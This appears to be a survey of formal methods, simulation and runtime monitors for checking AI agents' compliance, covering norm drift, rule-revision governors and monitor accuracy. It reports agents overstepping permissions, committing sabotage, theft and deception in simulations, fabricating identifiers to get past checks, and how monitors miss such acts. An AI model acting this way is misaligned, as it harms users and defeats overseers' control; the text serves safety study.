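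Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An STREL-based Formulation of Spatial Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, measure recovery in distance instead of time. In their example, a solar-powered rover with enough charge for 9 km can reach one charging location after 7 km and then drive 17 km with places to recharge along the way, or reach another after 8 km and then drive 27 km. They rename durability "persistency", but they require it only over a finite distance, so the term does not mean persistence in the sense of ◇□p.

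### Harm and repetition

The score depends only on when the agent is in N. A breach affects it because the agent never returns from B. But an agent that emails a customer's file outside the company during a two-task exception, then completes 40 normal tasks, still scores (3, 10). To rule this out, the designers need a separate claim about what happens during the departure, such as □¬leak, and the state has to record leaks.

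Short departures can also add up. An agent could alternate forever between five tasks in E and 30 in N. Every departure would meet both limits exactly, yet the check would be off for one task in seven. A cap on the number of unchecked tasks in any hundred, or a lifetime limit on exceptions, would prevent this.

Both remedies assume that "normal" keeps its meaning, and under norm drift it does not.

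### A standard that moves

To represent norm drift, the modeller has to make the standard part of the state. Let *x* be the value that people judge and *s* the standard they currently apply. Suppose each new value may exceed the standard by at most 1 and then becomes the standard itself:

x′ ≤ s + 1, s′ = x′.

If *x* starts at 10 and rises by 1 at every step, it passes every check against the moving standard, which limits only the size of each step. At step 11 it reaches 21 and violates the fixed limit □(x ≤ 20). Passing every single-step check therefore does not prove that *x* stays within a fixed limit.

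Averaging over past values slows the drift but does not stop it. Suppose the standard is the mean of the last nine values, which all start at 10. The value can then rise by about 0.2 per step in the long run, and it passes 20 after a little under 50 steps.

Detecting the drift requires a fixed reference point. In another invented example, staff rate the urgency of each request to switch off the approval check, with 10 for a complete outage. They grant a request if it is at most one point less urgent than the last one they granted. If the first request they grant is rated 10, then after seven more exceptions they could be granting requests rated 3 without anyone having broken the rule. A log that records only "granted under the current rule" would not show this change. The log also has to include each rating and the rule in force at the time, so that someone can compare both with the original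 standard.

An agent that gets worse against a fixed standard produces more violations. Under norm drift, the standard moves along with the behaviour, so the number of recorded violations can stay at zero.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process in organisations the *normalisation of deviance*. Her 1996 book examined the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) uses as its starting point. For years, engineers had openly documented erosion of the O-ring seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and each safe flight made the erosion seem more acceptable. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against flying in freezing weather. By then, pressure from a delayed schedule had reversed the burden of proof,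 so the engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe instead of somebody having to show that it was safe. Managers overruled them, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven astronauts.

According to Vaughan, the people who authorised the launch sincerely believed it was safe, because the organisation had gradually changed what counted as acceptable evidence.

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind such drift. Pressure to deliver discourages caution, and people treat past success as proof of safety. The division of labour keeps warnings from reaching people who could act on them, and regulators grow too close to the companies they oversee. They also find these mechanisms in the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, where improvised workarounds had become routine, and in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where Boeing employees did much of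 the certification work that the regulator was supposed to oversee.

Investigators have documented all three disasters in great detail, but Barkett and colleagues selected cases that had ended badly. As they acknowledge, the cases show how the mechanisms operate but not how often those mechanisms lead to failure. An organisation that relaxed an overcautious rule and suffered no harm would be unlikely to attract an inquiry.

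The application to AI companies rests on analogy. Some of the underlying facts are public. The companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, and several safety researchers have resigned, saying that products took priority. The claim that the companies' standards are shifting is an inference from these facts. Barkett and colleagues also cite the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems. The escape revealed a capability of the package registry that OpenAI had overlooked, but it does not by itself show that anyone had relaxed a standard.

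The paper admits that it has no "smoking gun", since the same public record also fits organisations that are learning. It proposes a partial test based on successive versions of the companies' safety policies. Revisions should follow new safety information if the companies are learning, but follow competitors' moves and use more permissive language if deviance is becoming normal. The revision histories are public, so researchers can run this test without waiting for a disaster. But the results could be hard to interpret when a competitor's release and a new safety finding fall in the same month.

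### Certifying a change to the rules

Sometimes a standard ought to change. For example, new sensors or different staffing can make a hospital's time limit for responding to low-oxygen alarms unsuitable. In *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, Lanotte (2026) lets an AI propose a new version of such a rule, while a separate program, the *governor*, determines whether it takes effect. The method's guarantees do not depend on the AI being competent or honest.

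Each rule has the form

trigger ⇒_{λ,[a,b]} response.

After a trigger, such as an alarm, the response must follow between *a* and *b* time units later in at least a share λ of cases. Each trigger creates an *obligation*, which succeeds or fails. Lanotte divides both sides of the rule into a core part, which the designer fixes, and an adaptive part:

trigger = core trigger ∨ adaptive trigger

response = core response ∧ adaptive response.

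A revision may replace one adaptive part and change λ, *a* and *b* within a range also fixed by the designer. The "or" ensures that the rule always covers the core triggers, and the "and" ensures that a response counts as a success only if it includes the core response. Every permitted revision preserves both properties, so by induction they hold after any number of revisions.

The fixed range serves the same purpose as the limit of 20 in the drift example. Revisions may loosen the rule repeatedly, and the governor tests each proposal against the proposal's own λ, so without the range a series of approved revisions could lower λ indefinitely.

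A new version of a rule applies only to obligations that arise after it takes effect. Suppose the rule allows three minutes to respond to an alarm, and a nurse responds after six. Under Lanotte's semantics, the response is late regardless of how the rule is revised after the alarm sounds. If a revision at minute four extended the limit to eight minutes and also applied to pending alarms, the same response would count as on time.

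The evidence for a proposal must also be new. An AI that searches past records for a better rule will tend to find one that fits those records, partly by chance. The governor therefore fixes the proposal first and then counts only obligations that begin later, while the old rule stays in force. After *q* completed obligations with a success rate of p̂, it computes the lower bound

L = p̂ − √(ln(1/δ_q) / 2q), where δ_q = 6δ/(π²q²).

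The proposal passes when L reaches λ. The permitted probability of error is δ. Because the values of δ_q for all *q* add up to δ, the governor can check after every obligation without exceeding this probability.

Lanotte tested this precaution in a simulation where the threshold was 90% and the true success rate was 89.9%, so no proposal should have passed. An ordinary statistical test, repeated after each new result, accepted 190 of 1,000 proposals, while Lanotte's bound accepted none. But the bound is slow. When the true rate was 98%, it needed a median of 1,461 obligations, compared with 240 for a sharper test that assumes independent outcomes.

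Repeated revisions create a similar problem, because even a small chance of error adds up over a system's lifetime. Lanotte gives each revision a share of a fixed *lifetime error budget*. With a budget of 5%, the first revision might receive 2.5%, the next 1.25%, and so on. The governor then has at most a 5% chance of ever activating a rule whose test cases had an average success probability below the required level, however many revisions follow. This guarantee requires limiting each version of the rule to one proposal, so if that proposal never passes, the rule cannot change again.

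### When the total hides the cases that matter

A proposal can pass a test on all cases while failing the cases that the core exists to protect. Suppose protected cases make up 5% of the total and succeed 40% of the time, while the rest succeed 95% of the time. The overall rate is

0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9225,

which passes a 90% threshold. Even if every protected case failed, the total would still be 90.25%. The unchanged core does not prevent this, because it determines which cases the rule covers and what counts as a response, but not how often the response comes.

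Lanotte's remedy is to compute a second lower bound from the protected cases alone and compare it with a threshold that the AI cannot change. In the experiments, all unprotected cases succeeded and both thresholds were 90%:

| Share of protected cases | Their success rate | Accepted on the total alone | Accepted with both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| 7% | 0% | 167 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
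| 20% | 88% | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 20% | 92% | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 20% | 95% | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The drawback appears in the fourth row, where proposals met the protected threshold but the simulation ended before the governor had enough evidence to accept them. With one typical setting, the second test needs at least 928 protected cases, even if all of them succeed. If protected cases are 1% of the total, the governor has to wait for about 92,800 cases.

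Another experiment followed sequences of revisions while the success rate in protected cases fell in stages from 99% to 55%. In 27 of 100 histories, a governor that tested only the total activated a revision while the protected-case rate was below 90%, although all its certificates were correct about the total. With both tests, the governor never did this.

Lanotte also simulated 30,000 hospital alarms. The AI proposed extending the response window from three time units to eight. Under the new rule, the success rate was 95.3% overall but only 60.8% for critical alarms. The test on the overall rate accepted the change after 3,321 alarms, while the combined test never accepted it.

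These experiments show that the failure is possible and that the second test detects it. They do not show how common the failure is, because Lanotte chose the success rates rather than taking them from patient data. The AI was a small statistical model that was given only overall success rates. A language model that understood the governor might look for weaknesses the experiments did not include, such as important cases the designer had left out of the core.

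The certificate also covers only cases that have already occurred. Two hospitals could produce identical records until a new rule takes effect and then diverge the next day. The conclusion that the rule will keep working therefore assumes that later cases resemble the test cases. Lanotte states this *stability assumption* separately because no finite record can establish it. The assumption is least reliable when conditions are already changing, which is also when people are most likely to want a new rule.

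### Agents that exceed their authorisation

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents exceed their permissions when no attacker is involved. The benchmark contains 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. In one task, a user wants a summary of a quarterly financial report for the marketing team. The report is enough, but an agent may also open confidential board minutes and add next quarter's budget plans to the summary.

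The test covered 13 models from the Claude, Qwen, Llama, MiniMax and Mistral families. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of its runs and exceeded its authority in 57%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the highest rate of exceeding its authority, at 61%. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest, at 3%, but it completed only 27% of its runs. More capable models generally exceeded their authority more often, although the shortcuts were mostly unnecessary, since at least one run succeeded without a violation on 86% of the tasks.

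Cao and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often models take forbidden shortcuts in ordinary use. The automatic filter accepted a task only if at least two of eight trial runs included a forbidden shortcut. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was one of the two models used in those trials, which may have contributed to its high rate on the benchmark. In a human check of 20 tasks, the intended permitted route fully worked in only 14.

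The benchmark gives each task a fixed list of forbidden tool calls and counts a whole run as drift if the agent makes a single call on the list. In temporal logic, it tests □¬forbidden. Despite the benchmark's name, the results do not show norm drift, because they do not measure whether an agent's own idea of what is permitted changes.

The paper also reports that drift is "persistent", which here means that it recurs when the same model attempts the same task again. For the three models with the highest rates, tasks that produced any violation did so in 83% to 86% of attempts on average. Each attempt starts afresh, so an earlier violation cannot influence a later one. These rates are good evidence of repeated breaches and rule out bad luck as the main explanation.

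The timing of violations within a run comes closer to showing a change over time. Agents tended to collect too much data between 20% and 50% of the way through a run, and typically exceeded the task's scope or duration at 60% to 80%. But the benchmark places each temptation in the result of an earlier permitted call, so this pattern may partly reflect that placement. Different kinds of violation peaking at different points is also not the same as one kind becoming more frequent.

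A test for norm drift would give an agent with a lasting memory a long series of tasks. Researchers would let a small violation pass without comment on some tasks, then measure whether the agent went further on the next task than an otherwise identical agent without that experience. Cao and colleagues say they did not measure behaviour that carries over between sessions.

### Which standard to fix, and who may change it

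Each of these methods needs a fixed reference, whether that is the legitimate states, the condition φ, the limit of 20, or Lanotte's core and permitted range. Logic can show what follows from this reference, but not which reference to choose. If the original limit was too cautious, a value of 21 may be an improvement, but a monitor that compares it with the starting point will still report drift.

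Lanotte's framework makes the designer's choice of what to protect explicit, but no easier. If the core trigger is left empty, there is no separate test on protected cases. If the core response is too strict, no useful revision is possible, and the hospital keeps a rule that no longer suits its patients. Lanotte advises designers to protect the situations in which a failure would be dangerous, even when those are rare and slow to test. Identifying these situations requires medical judgment.

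It is just as hard to determine from a model whether a revision is legitimate. Suppose the staff decide that the deploying agent may change a website's colours without approval. They might have reviewed 500 such changes and found them all harmless and easy to reverse. Or they might have missed a deadline and wanted fewer delays. The old and new rules are the same in both histories, so no condition on the rules alone can distinguish them.

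The usual remedy is to record the missing history. A specification can require every revision to have a written reason, a named approver, and evidence that predates the decision. A verifier can then prove that no revision takes effect without all three, but not that the written reason was the real one or that the approver was under no pressure to approve it.

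## What simulated and monitored runs can show

A proof requires a model that people can search or reason about, and many AI systems have no such model. A simulator only has to compute the next state from the current one, so it can produce runs of a system with too many states to list. It can include a language model that only its developer can inspect, by calling the model and using its output. Simulation is also the natural choice when a claim is about a frequency, such as "fewer than 1% of runs contain a breach", or when the behaviour arises from many agents or people reacting to one another. However, its conclusions rest on a sample of runs rather than all of them.

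### How many runs are enough

The original deploying agent, which can go from E to B, has about a 31% chance of a breach within 1,000 tasks. *Statistical model checking* can estimate that figure without solving equations. Each simulated run starts in N, and the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every task. In N, a number below 0.02 moves the agent to E. In E, a number below 0.50 moves it back to N, one between 0.50 and 0.99 leaves it in E, and one above 0.99 moves it to B. The estimate is the share of runs that reach B within 1,000 tasks.

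Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs required. If p is the true probability and p̂ the share observed in *n* independent runs, then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Suppose the estimate should be within one percentage point of the truth with 95% confidence. Setting ε = 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05 gives n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,450 runs.

The formula does not depend on the number of states, so the same 18,450 runs are enough however many states there are. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. The inequality gives a conservative estimate because it has to hold for every possible p. For a probability near 31%, the usual normal approximation needs only about 8,300 runs.

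A laptop can simulate the three-state agent 18,450 times in seconds. With a real language model, the same study would take about 15 million tasks, which would cost $1.5 million at a hypothetical ten cents per task. A more typical test of 300 runs gives an estimate that could be off by almost eight percentage points.

Small failure rates need a different calculation. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Supporting the claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, because this chance then falls to 5% for p = 0.0001. If one run fails, the number of runs needed rises to about 47,400.

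These figures assume independent runs drawn from the conditions the claim is about. Replaying the same 50 test conversations 600 times each produces 30,000 runs but provides very little evidence about customers who behave differently from the customers in those conversations.

### Rare failures and searches for counterexamples

Plain simulation is inefficient when failures are rare, because almost every run ends without one. The chance that the deploying agent goes straight from N to E to B in its first two tasks is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. Estimating this probability with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 500,000 runs.

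*Importance sampling* makes the failure common and then corrects for having done so. Suppose the simulator raises both probabilities to 0.5. A quarter of all runs now go straight to B. Each of them counts not as 1 but as

(0.02/0.5) × (0.01/0.5) = 0.0008,

which is how much less likely that run is under the original probabilities. The average is 0.25 × 0.0008 = 0.0002, the correct answer, and 300 runs give the same precision as the 500,000. The correction requires the true probability of every step that the modeller alters. A modeller knows that number for a simulated tool failure but often not for the answer of a commercial language model. A poor choice of new probabilities can also make the main route to failure rarer, and the estimate may then look precise while being far too low.

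*Splitting* avoids the correction. The simulator saves the state whenever a run gets closer to failure, for example when it enters E, and starts many new runs from there. It then estimates the chance of reaching B by multiplying the chance of reaching E by the chance of going on from E to B. This works with a black-box agent as long as the simulator can restore the full state, including the agent's conversation and the data in its tools.

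One failing run is enough to refute the claim that no run ever fails, without estimating a probability. A search program can look for such a run by changing a starting speed or a simulated customer's message, running the model again, and keeping the changes that bring the signal temporal logic margin closer to zero. Bak and Tran's backward search found ACAS Xu collisions that random encounters had almost no chance of producing. The share of failures in such a search is not a failure rate, because the search deliberately looks for unusual cases. A search that finds no failures also doesn't prove that none exist.

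### Claims without a time limit

Simulated runs are finite, so they can miss breaches that would happen later. About 69% of the original agent's 1,000-task runs contain no breach, although a breach is certain over unlimited time. Longer runs don't solve this problem, because a rare enough breach can still be missed however long the run is.

One remedy is to assume a known minimum probability for every step that can occur, an assumption that also helps reinforcement learning. Suppose that minimum is 0.01 and the repaired agent has begun 459 tasks in E without reaching B. If a step from E to B were possible, the chance of not having seen it would be below 1%. The agent takes about 12,000 tasks to be in E that often, and by then the evidence against a step from N to B is far stronger. One can then conclude that the agent will never leave N and E. The same assumption refutes ◇□N, because an agent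 confined to two states that lead to each other keeps visiting both. A finite run alone cannot refute this property. However, nobody knows the minimum probability for a language model.

### When the simulator is wrong

A confidence interval from simulated runs measures only sampling error, so it does not account for wrong assumptions in the simulator. Suppose the modeller assumes that an exception turns into a breach with probability 0.005 per task, when the true figure is 0.01. A million simulated runs would put the 1,000-task risk at 17.3%, give or take 0.14 percentage points. The true risk is 31.4%, and more runs would only narrow the interval around 17.3%.

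Dalrymple and colleagues' bound for world models can account for the simulator's error by widening the interval, but this requires a known limit on that error, which is rarely available.

A simulated environment can also change how an agent behaves. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, cites audits in which Google DeepMind gave Gemini models simulated coding and research tasks with incentives to misbehave. The models committed sabotage in about 2–3% of runs, but in only a fraction of a percent after the auditors made the scenarios more natural. Each figure may be accurate for its own scenarios, but a confidence interval around either one would not include the other.

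### Mixing agents from different companies

Some behaviour appears only when agents interact for a long time. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) studies such behaviour in a simulated town where ten agents live for 15 days. The town has more than 40 locations and live news and weather, and the agents have lasting memories and over 120 tools. They can propose rules, which pass with 70% of the vote. They need energy, which costs credits, and die if they run out of it. The rules forbid theft, violence and arson, but the agents have tools that let them do all three.

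Four towns each ran on a single model, and a fifth mixed all four. The violation rate is the number of successful punches, thefts and arson attacks as a share of all actions:

| Model | Survivors in its own town | Violation rate in its own town | Violation rate in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
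| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% |

The largest change is the tenfold drop for Grok. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the better-behaved majority restrained the Grok agents, and that Claude, which had a clean record in its own town, picked up some bad behavior. They conclude that how safely an agent behaves depends partly on the other agents it lives with.

The evidence for Claude is thin. Its two agents in the mixed town took 8,168 actions, of which three (0.04%) were violations, all by the same agent. The figures for each town come from one representative run, though Akkil and colleagues repeated each setup several times and saw the same broad pattern. Because the agents react to one another, their actions are not independent, and each town is statistically closer to one observation than to thousands.

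The mixed town had only two or three agents per model, and agents with the same model behaved very differently. One Gemini agent broke the rules in 7.8% of its actions and another in 0.6%. The three Grok agents had only three of the ten roles, so part of their improvement could come from the roles they happened to get. Grok's own town died out within four days, so its rate covers only a short and desperate period. In the mixed town, the total number of crimes rose quickly and then levelled off, but this may be partly because seven of the ten agents died.

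The simulator also rewards some prohibited behavior. Each agent must keep up its level of "influence", and the instructions list punching and intimidating others among the ways to do so, while also stating that physical violence is a crime. Without that incentive, the town might have had far fewer violations.

The experiment shows that a violation rate measured among one group of agents may not hold in another. An operator who used Grok's violation rate in a town of Grok agents to predict its rate in the mixed town would have been wrong by a factor of ten. The same caution applies to a Markov chain fitted to one agent's logs.

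### When nobody knows the parameters

The deploying agent's probabilities are invented, and those of a real agent can at least be estimated from logs. For some questions there is neither a table nor a log. In 2026 EleutherAI modelled whether people keep control as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. The model divides this work into cooperative and uncooperative labour. Uncooperative labour makes later systems harder to oversee and passes on the same tendency. Its share *q* changes according to

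q′ = γ(F_u/F − q),

F_u = (1 − O)(k_c(1 − q) + k_h·h + k_u·q).

F is all new production and F_u is the uncooperative part, so *q* moves towards the uncooperative share of new production. The factor γ sets how fast old systems are replaced. The bracket adds up three sources of uncooperative labour: cooperative AI that produces it by accident (at rate k_c), humans who do the same (k_h, with *h* the ratio of human to AI labour), and uncooperative AI that reproduces itself (k_u). O is the share of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed. It rises with monitoring work and falls as systems become more opaque and uncooperative AI gets better at evasion.

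With EleutherAI's central estimates, *q* starts at 5% and settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk. Either halving the rate of accidental production or roughly tripling the monitoring would bring *q* below 10%. EleutherAI acknowledges that several of the estimates are little more than guesses. For example, no direct measurement of k_u exists, so EleutherAI sets it to 1, which means that uncooperative labour reproduces as well as cooperative labour.

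A *parameter sweep* deals with this ignorance by running the model on many combinations of parameters drawn from plausible ranges. In EleutherAI's sweep, 35% of the sampled worlds stay below the 10% line. This share depends on how the modeller sampled the parameters, so it should not be read as a 35% chance of a good future.

For the deploying agent, the choice of sampling distribution alone can greatly change the share of samples that meet the target. The agent's 1,000-task risk is below 5% if an exception turns into a breach with a probability of less than about 0.0013 per task. Suppose we know only that this probability lies between 0.0001 and 0.02. If the sweep draws it uniformly from that range, 6% of the samples meet the target, compared with 48% if the sweep draws its logarithm uniformly, which is just as reasonable for a quantity of unknown size.

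Other conclusions from a sweep are more reliable. If the equations are right and the sweep produces both good and bad outcomes within the plausible parameter ranges, existing knowledge does not settle the question. A sweep can also show which parameters determine the outcome and so are worth measuring. In EleutherAI's model, the long-run outcome depends heavily on k_c and k_u and hardly at all on the initial share of uncooperative labour.

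The sweep also tests whether observed misbehaviour gives early warning of a bad outcome. Among sampled worlds where observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI labour catches up with human labour, 60% end well, compared with 29% of those where it is higher. But for every path that ends well, there is one that ends badly, and the two rates of observed misbehaviour always stay within two percentage points of each other. EleutherAI therefore concludes that a clean record cannot certify safety. However, it puts today's observed rate at about 2.5%, so two points is a loose match, and a more precise measurement might distinguish some of these paths.

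A parameter sweep doesn't test whether the model's equations are right. In EleutherAI's model, all the misbehaviour that developers observe today reproduces itself in later systems, though the post acknowledges that this is not true now. If only a tenth of it did, the uncooperative share would settle at around 1.5% instead of 25%. This assumption has more effect than most of the parameters in the sweep.

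### Reading a log one step at a time

A monitor observes the real system, so it avoids the simulator's errors. But it observes only the run that actually happens, and only up to the present. It therefore gives each formula one of three verdicts: "violated" if no continuation of the run can satisfy the formula, "satisfied" if every continuation does, and "undecided" otherwise.

*Formula progression* is one way to compute these verdicts. After each step, the monitor replaces the formula with what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. To progress □φ, it progresses φ through the current step and keeps □φ as a requirement for the future. For ◇φ, it progresses φ and keeps ◇φ as an alternative. For φ W ψ, either ψ must hold now, or φ must hold now and φ W ψ must hold afterwards. If the remaining formula is "true" or "false", that is the verdict.

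This example uses an invented log from the invoice agent and two rules. The agent may not pay before approval, written ¬pay W approve, and it must eventually pay every invoice, written □(invoice → ◇pay).

| Step | Event | What remains of the approval rule | What remains of the payment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An invoice arrives | ¬pay W approve | ◇pay ∧ □(invoice → ◇pay) |
| 2 | The agent looks up the supplier | ¬pay W approve | ◇pay ∧ □(invoice → ◇pay) |
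| 3 | The manager approves | true | ◇pay ∧ □(invoice → ◇pay) |
| 4 | The agent pays | true | □(invoice → ◇pay) |

The approval rule is satisfied at step 3. If the agent had paid at step 2, the remainder would have been "false" and the verdict "violated". The payment rule stays undecided throughout. After step 1 the monitor can show that a payment is outstanding, but the rule has no deadline, so the monitor can never report the payment as late.

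Progression sometimes fails to reach a verdict that already follows from the formula. No run satisfies ◇pay ∧ □¬pay, which requires the agent to pay eventually and also never to pay. But as long as the agent doesn't pay, progression returns the formula unchanged and the monitor reports "undecided". Such formulas are rare in real specifications, and checking for contradictions beforehand removes them.

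### Monitors compared with language-model judges

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses progression to monitor language-model agents. In its system, TRAC, a language model labels each step with the propositions that are true there, such as "pay" or "approve", and an ordinary program then progresses the formulas. The usual alternative is to give a language model the whole log and the rules in English and ask it to find the violations.

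They compared the two methods on logs from three text-based environments. In one, an agent plans deliveries of 20 packages with a single truck, under rules such as "deliver package 3 before package 2". In another, it cooks a meal and may take the knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps. In the third, it does a science experiment with a thermometer, and after opening a door it must go through at the next step.

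TRAC was more accurate than the judges in all three environments. Even with a small labeller, Qwen 2.5 7B, it did at least as well as much larger judges such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving the judges the correct labels for every step did not reliably help them, so their main difficulty was probably keeping track of the order of events.

The reference answers came from TRAC's own formulas with perfect labels, which is a fair way to define what the formulas require. But the judges worked from English versions of the rules, so any mismatch between an English rule and its formula counted against the judges.

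Alamdari and colleagues ran a separate, cleaner test with artificial logs. They asked models whether event A occurs and event B follows later, and varied the distance between the two from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models got worse once the distance reached about ten steps and eventually fell to near chance. Frontier models handled this rule, but they also got worse when the rule branched into 16 possible sequences of events. The models had no tools. A judge that can write and run a short program would have little trouble with such logs, and would in effect be building its own monitor.

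TRAC can also try to prevent violations. Before the agent acts, it samples several possible continuations of up to three steps and estimates how often they break a rule. If the risk is too high, it picks a safer action from five samples, reminds the agent of what the formula still requires, or hands the step to a model instructed only to obey the rules. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these three interventions reduced violations with little loss in task performance. This somewhat overstates the benefit in practice, because an operator has to choose an intervention before seeing the results.

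### Blocking a call before it runs

Agent-C, a system Kamath and colleagues introduced in December 2025, checks every tool call before the agent can make it. It keeps a record of past calls, their results and the relevant data in the shop's systems. An SMT solver determines whether adding the proposed call to this record would break a rule. If so, Agent-C makes the language model generate a different call. With open-weight models, it can replace a single argument while the call is still being generated, but with commercial models it has to request a whole new call.

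The login rule shows how much detail this takes. Before the agent looks up an order, an identity check must have succeeded, the order must exist, and the customer identified must be the one who placed it. A rule that required only an identity check would let a customer log in and read another customer's orders.

On simulated retail and airline tasks without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 83.7%. With Agent-C, both reached 100%. The 100% follows from the design, because the test checks the same rules that Agent-C enforces. The test would not reveal an incorrectly written rule.

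The effect on completed tasks is more informative. With enforcement, the share of tasks completed rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. On the retail tasks, the open-weight Qwen3-32B went from 25.5% to 53.3%. But Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the policy, so a refund paid to the wrong account already counted as a failure without enforcement. The results show that enforcement turned some violations into proper solutions, but not that agents finish more tasks of every kind.

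### What enforcement costs

These results seem to conflict with the finding in Dantas and colleagues' review that blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and completed in most settings. That finding comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which used the same family of retail and airline tasks. In its system, a language model verifier rejects calls it considers unsafe and explains why, and the agent tries again. After three rejections in a row, the system lets the last proposal through.

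The study's own results do not support the idea that blocking caused the low figure. In the table, a task counts as safe if the agent completed it without any violation:

| Model and tasks | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed safely, with verifier | All completed, no verifier | All completed, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
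| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

Safe completion was just as low, or lower, without a verifier, and these small models failed most of the tasks either way. Runs in which the verifier rejected something but no tool returned an error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither problem, so rejections seem to have lowered the success rate only slightly. The clearest drawback was that agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, although part of that went to a planning stage that the simpler agent lacked.

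The 94% rate, for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, is the highest in the study. Yet almost every completed task in that setting still contained a violation, which is hard to reconcile with a verifier that stops nearly all of them. The verifier and the later audit probably checked for different things. Most of the violations the audit found there were invented identifiers. In one run, a customer refused to give any personal details, and the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The shop's software accepted this, and the agent continued. Such a lookup looks like a proper identity check to a verifier that reads only the text of a call.

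The audit may also have been too strict. It counts identifiers that the agent did not retrieve from the shop's systems, and taken literally, that includes an order number the customer typed in. In Kamath and colleagues' test, unprotected frontier models followed their policy about 80% of the time and weaker open-weight models 38% of the time, so a rate close to zero is surprising even for small models.

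Dantas and colleagues give this unreplicated result their lowest rating for certainty. The closest thing to a second test is Agent-C, where safe completion went up. Agent-C used mostly stronger models and an exact check instead of a language model's judgment, so comparing the two studies cannot show which difference matters more. Sah and colleagues themselves recommend an exact check, in which a program rejects any identifier it cannot trace to an earlier tool result.

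### Wrong labels

Every monitor depends on labels, and the guarantee that Alamdari and colleagues prove for TRAC assumes the labels are perfect. In their tests, language models labelled about 98% of propositions correctly in the science environment, but only 77% to 79% in the delivery environment, where using a larger model barely helped.

The harm from a wrong label depends on the formula. Suppose a labeller sees an approval where there is none in 1% of steps. If the invoice agent makes an unapproved payment after 50 steps, the chance that a false "approve" has already turned the approval rule into "true" is about 39%. In that case, the monitor has stopped checking the rule and misses the payment. A false "pay" before approval leaves the rule permanently violated. TRAC therefore has a version that restarts the formula after each final verdict, which limits the effect of a wrong label but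 also discards the record of genuine approvals.

A monitor that catches every violation can still be useless if it raises too many false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which generic temporal rules raised an alarm on 29.3% of harmless agent runs. If one run in a hundred contained a real violation and a monitor using these rules caught them all, only about 3% of its alarms would be genuine, and staff would soon stop reading them.

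Labelling errors also distort frequencies, and a larger sample does not help. If a monitor flags a share *a* of runs, catches a share *s* of the real violations and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless runs, the true rate is

(a − f)/(s − f).

With *a* = 5%, *s* = 80% and *f* = 2%, the true rate is about 3.8%. The correction works only if someone has measured *s* and *f* by checking a sample of runs by hand, including runs the monitor did not flag.

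Akkil and colleagues did part of this for their simulated towns. A language model flagged 28 actions in the mixed town as deceptive. When the researchers compared these with the credit ledger and other records, they could confirm 12. Seven were not deception, in some cases because an agent had truthfully reported someone else's theft. The researchers could not check the other nine. They did not examine the actions the model left unflagged, so the number it missed is unknown.

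The most reliable labels come from events that software records anyway, such as a payment or a completed identity check. But a monitor that uses only those events misses part of an agent's conduct. In the Claude town, a monitor that watched only the tools for violence, theft and arson would have reported no violations. Yet the credit ledger showed 18 cases in which agents begged others for credits, claiming to have none left, when they still had some.
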